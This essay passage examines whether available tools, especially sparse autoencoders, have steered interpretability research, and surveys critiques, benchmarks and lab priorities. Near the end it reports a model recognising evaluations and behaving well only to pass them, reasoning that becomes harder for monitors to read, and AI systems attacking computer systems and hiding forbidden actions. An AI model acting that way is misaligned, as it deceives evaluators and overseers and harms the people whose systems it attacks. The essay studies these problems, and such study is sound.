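Few university groups could spend that much on a tool, but anyone can download the result for free, so the price encourages people to use Google's SAEs instead of making their own. If the concept they care about is missing from the SAE, they can't tell whether the model lacks it too, and the obvious remedy is to retrain the SAE with different settings. Potts says that training thousands of small supervised models is in many respects cheaper than training one large SAE. That comparison favours his side a little, because someone has to name the concept before a supervised model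 can be trained. He replies that SAE researchers also supply hints, by adjusting the training until the features look right or by choosing text that suits the task.

The popularity of SAEs was at most partly a lottery win in Hooker's sense, because convenience alone can't explain it. SAEs do fit current hardware, since researchers train them by gradient descent and nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication. K-SVD, an older method with a similar goal, alternates between two kinds of optimisation step and would be more awkward to run at this scale. But SAEs also became more popular than taking the difference between average activations, which needs no training and beat SAEs in AxBench.

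Researchers also had a scientific reason to turn to SAEs. They believed that networks were tangled, and SAEs seemed to offer a way to untangle them without having to specify in advance what to look for. Cammarata, who now rejects that belief, describes SAEs as a fallback after studying neurons directly seemed hopeless. If superposition had been as well established as people thought, investing heavily in SAEs would have been reasonable, though perhaps not for nearly the whole field at once.

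The better evidence that SAEs had begun to determine the research questions comes from people who worked on them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made slower progress than it could have. The team had compared SAE designs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, a question that arises only because SAEs exist. Several new designs did better on this measure. But short of a perfect reconstruction, which was never likely, the team could not say how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let people do.

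Google DeepMind reports learning far more from tasks with a clear outcome, including Smith and colleagues' test on harmful requests. It says it gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was devoting to them, though it still considers them useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Potts objects to how SAEs fell out of favour as much as to how they rose. He says that negative results made little difference until influential people inside the SAE movement began to publish their own, and that opinion then swung so sharply that people who had learned SAEs were useful for only some tasks concluded that all interpretability research was useless. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, August 2025) says that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism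 to dismissal, even though the number of success stories was rising fast.

Anthropic had shifted its attention from SAEs to transcoders, which imitate what a component of the model computes instead of reconstructing a single activation. Both methods rest on the assumption that a sparse substitute can explain the original. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variant.

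### Surveys and earlier complaints

Several people have tried to judge the field's output as a whole, but most measured whether the work was useful, not whether the available tools had determined its subject. Orgad and colleagues looked at the reviews for a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability and found that 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who said the work was not actionable enough. It is hard to know whether this is high. Authors had presumably tried to meet the workshop's request for actionable work, which would lower the figure, but reviewers were looking for this fault and one complaint was enough for a paper to count, which would raise it.

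In a 2024 study of citations, Mosbach and colleagues found that other researchers cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas. Few credit a paper with changing how they trained, designed or evaluated a model. This is weak evidence of wasted effort, since ideas can take years to affect practice, and a researcher who builds a better model may not cite the paper that gave her the idea.

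Orgad and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. A conference can accept a paper because its method is new, even if the paper doesn't show that the method is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical application as mere engineering. If Orgad and colleagues are right, these incentives push researchers towards new tools at least as much as towards easy uses of old ones.

Stephen Casper had made a related complaint in 2023. He found four papers with "interpretability" in the title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and thought that none had tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. Four papers are a very small sample, and they covered subjects such as saliency maps, not circuits. His reasoning matters more than the count. He argued that researchers who judge an explanation by whether it seems right to them will favour methods that work on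 simple mechanisms, because people can easily grasp those, and that publishing only the best examples favours methods with impressive best cases, regardless of their average performance.

Casper and his colleagues also ran a test that suggests researchers had neglected a question because they lacked tools for it. They planted twelve trojans in an image classifier, each a hidden trigger that makes the network give a wrong answer. Then they checked whether nine interpretability methods helped people pick out the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even the better methods averaged below 50 percent success. Casper chose those nine because he knew of no others that could be used for this task. Most tools explain what a network does with inputs that a researcher already has, and a trojan's trigger may not appear in any of them. A large literature had thus produced very little for people who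 need to know how a network might fail on an input nobody has seen. Researchers did eventually take up questions of this kind, in the later audits of models with hidden objectives.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in an essay the same year. He examined the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and rejected almost all of them. If he is right, that would be a reason to ask for less of this research, however good its tools became.

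### The case for following the tools

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argue that interpretability researchers are still working out the field's goals and need room to explore without benchmarks or settled rules about what counts as a result. Benchmarks reward small improvements on tasks someone has already thought of, but the most important findings may concern things nobody has thought of yet.

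Potts sympathises with this but sees a danger in it, based on his earlier career in linguistics. Noam Chomsky presented *The Minimalist Program* (1995) as a programme and not yet a theory, and it still has that status more than thirty years later, after intense study by other linguists. Potts thinks that fields without benchmarks are more subject to fashion, because famous groups get attention for whatever they do and others struggle to get a hearing. With a benchmark, a newcomer with an odd idea can at least point to a good score. He adds that AxBench took only a few months and very little money, so a rich laboratory could make a new benchmark whenever the old one became a constraint.

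The surge of research on SAEs partly supports both of them. As Potts would expect, the field did a lot of work on SAEs before anyone compared them properly with simple alternatives. But SAE researchers did have metrics to improve, and the metrics did not help. A metric that comes with the tool can be worse than none, because it makes people feel that they are making progress.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives a different argument for convenient settings, that they allow stricter tests. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand networks completely. He says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the toughest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and try to strengthen them over time. He admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive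 than one that passed an easier test years earlier.

Gao's team changes the model, training small transformers from scratch with most of the weights held at zero so that each part connects to only a few others. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the blocks of neurons. In the sparse models, Gao says, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and one person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

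Gao's team also used a stricter test. They replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, which contain much less information than the averages Wang and colleagues took over sentences of the same form.

A critic could call this the purest example of tool-led research, since the researchers built a model to suit their method. The circuits come from sparse models and may not resemble anything in an ordinary one. Gao accepts that the comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect and that the technique itself will not scale to the largest models. He also says that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to understand than those in the circuits his team isolated. He hopes that a fully understood small model would reveal patterns that make the next one easier to understand. He suggests linking a sparse model to an existing one on a narrow range of inputs.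 If that worked, it would answer much of the criticism.

Models designed to be interpretable are also expensive, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that they will become cheap enough for frontier systems. Current AI chips work best with dense matrices, in which few entries are zero, so sparse models may be closer to Hooker's original cases than SAEs are. If sparse models fail because they are too expensive to train on the available chips, that will not show that they were a bad way to make networks understandable.

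### Two laboratories put the problem first

Google DeepMind now advises researchers to work in the opposite order. They should choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a task on today's models that would measure progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning. They should use or invent something more complicated only when these fail. The team still allows curiosity-driven exploration but limits it to about two weeks, after which researchers must find a task they can use to test their findings or move on.

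The DeepMind team's main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind team says it is difficult to verify that such a change comes from removing the awareness and is not a side effect of disturbing the model.

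Under the new order of work, tools still influence which problems researchers choose. Google DeepMind also tells researchers to pick problems where they have a comparative advantage, which for its own staff often means experience in manipulating a model's internals. A researcher who looks for problems that suit her skills will still pass over important ones that don't. The rule about simple methods protects her, because she will find out early if a prompt would have solved the problem.

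Others object that practical tasks also influence which research survives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability requires the extra work of looking inside the model and then has to compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever outperforms them, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. In comments on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another, a sceptic of the field since at least 2021, thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a habit of deferring to admired researchers. If that is right, the wave of SAE research owed more to prestige than to the available tools.

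Gao gives a practical reason to continue some ambitious research. A fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, and the AI systems that matter most may be very different from current ones. The DeepMind team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and says an additional researcher is more likely to be useful elsewhere, but it does not ask people to abandon this research.

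Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had long aimed mainly to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science on how models think and generalise.

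Lindsey's team now works on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The reasons he gives for this work have little to do with which tools were available. The first is that people who rely on reading a model's text may now miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The second is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and researchers need to find out why.

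Events prompted these questions. It is less certain whether the tools can answer them, given Karvonen and colleagues' results. However, Anthropic's investigators can intervene on the model, which the predictors in that experiment could not do.

### Telling a first step from a habit

Most sciences begin with easy cases, so a single paper on GPT-2 can't show whether its author is working towards a harder question. A researcher who has a harder question in mind can usually name it and say which result on the easy one would make her move on or give up. DeepMind's SAE project had an ambitious goal, a readable version of any activation. But in 2024 it had no result that would have counted as failure, and it changed direction soon after it adopted tests that SAEs could fail.

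The cases should also get harder with time. Orgad and colleagues note that mainstream machine learning moved from handwritten digits to large collections of photographs, and they think interpretability has not yet matured in the same way. In some areas, it has advanced more than that suggests. Within about three years, researchers went from studying one sentence pattern in GPT-2 to tracing rhymes in a commercial model and auditing models with planted objectives. But the sentence pattern is still a standard test, so a new circuit-finding method that does well on it has met a standard from 2023.

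When a tool doesn't suit their question, researchers can report the failure or change the question. Aghzal and colleagues kept the web agent and reported that patching had failed. They could instead have simplified the task until patching worked, and readers of the resulting paper would not have known that the original question was about agents. Most decisions of this kind don't appear in published work, so even a complete list of popular models and tasks would be weak evidence of how tools shape research questions.

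The release of Gemma Scope offers a better comparison because Google published these SAEs for Gemma 2 in 2024, while other open models of similar size had nothing as extensive. Someone could count the interpretability papers on each model before and after the release, leave out those that evaluate SAEs themselves, and sort the rest by research question. If tools only make research easier, Gemma 2 should have gained papers, but with about the same mix of questions as papers on the other models. If tools also determine what researchers ask, the mix should have shifted towards questions answerable with a list of features.
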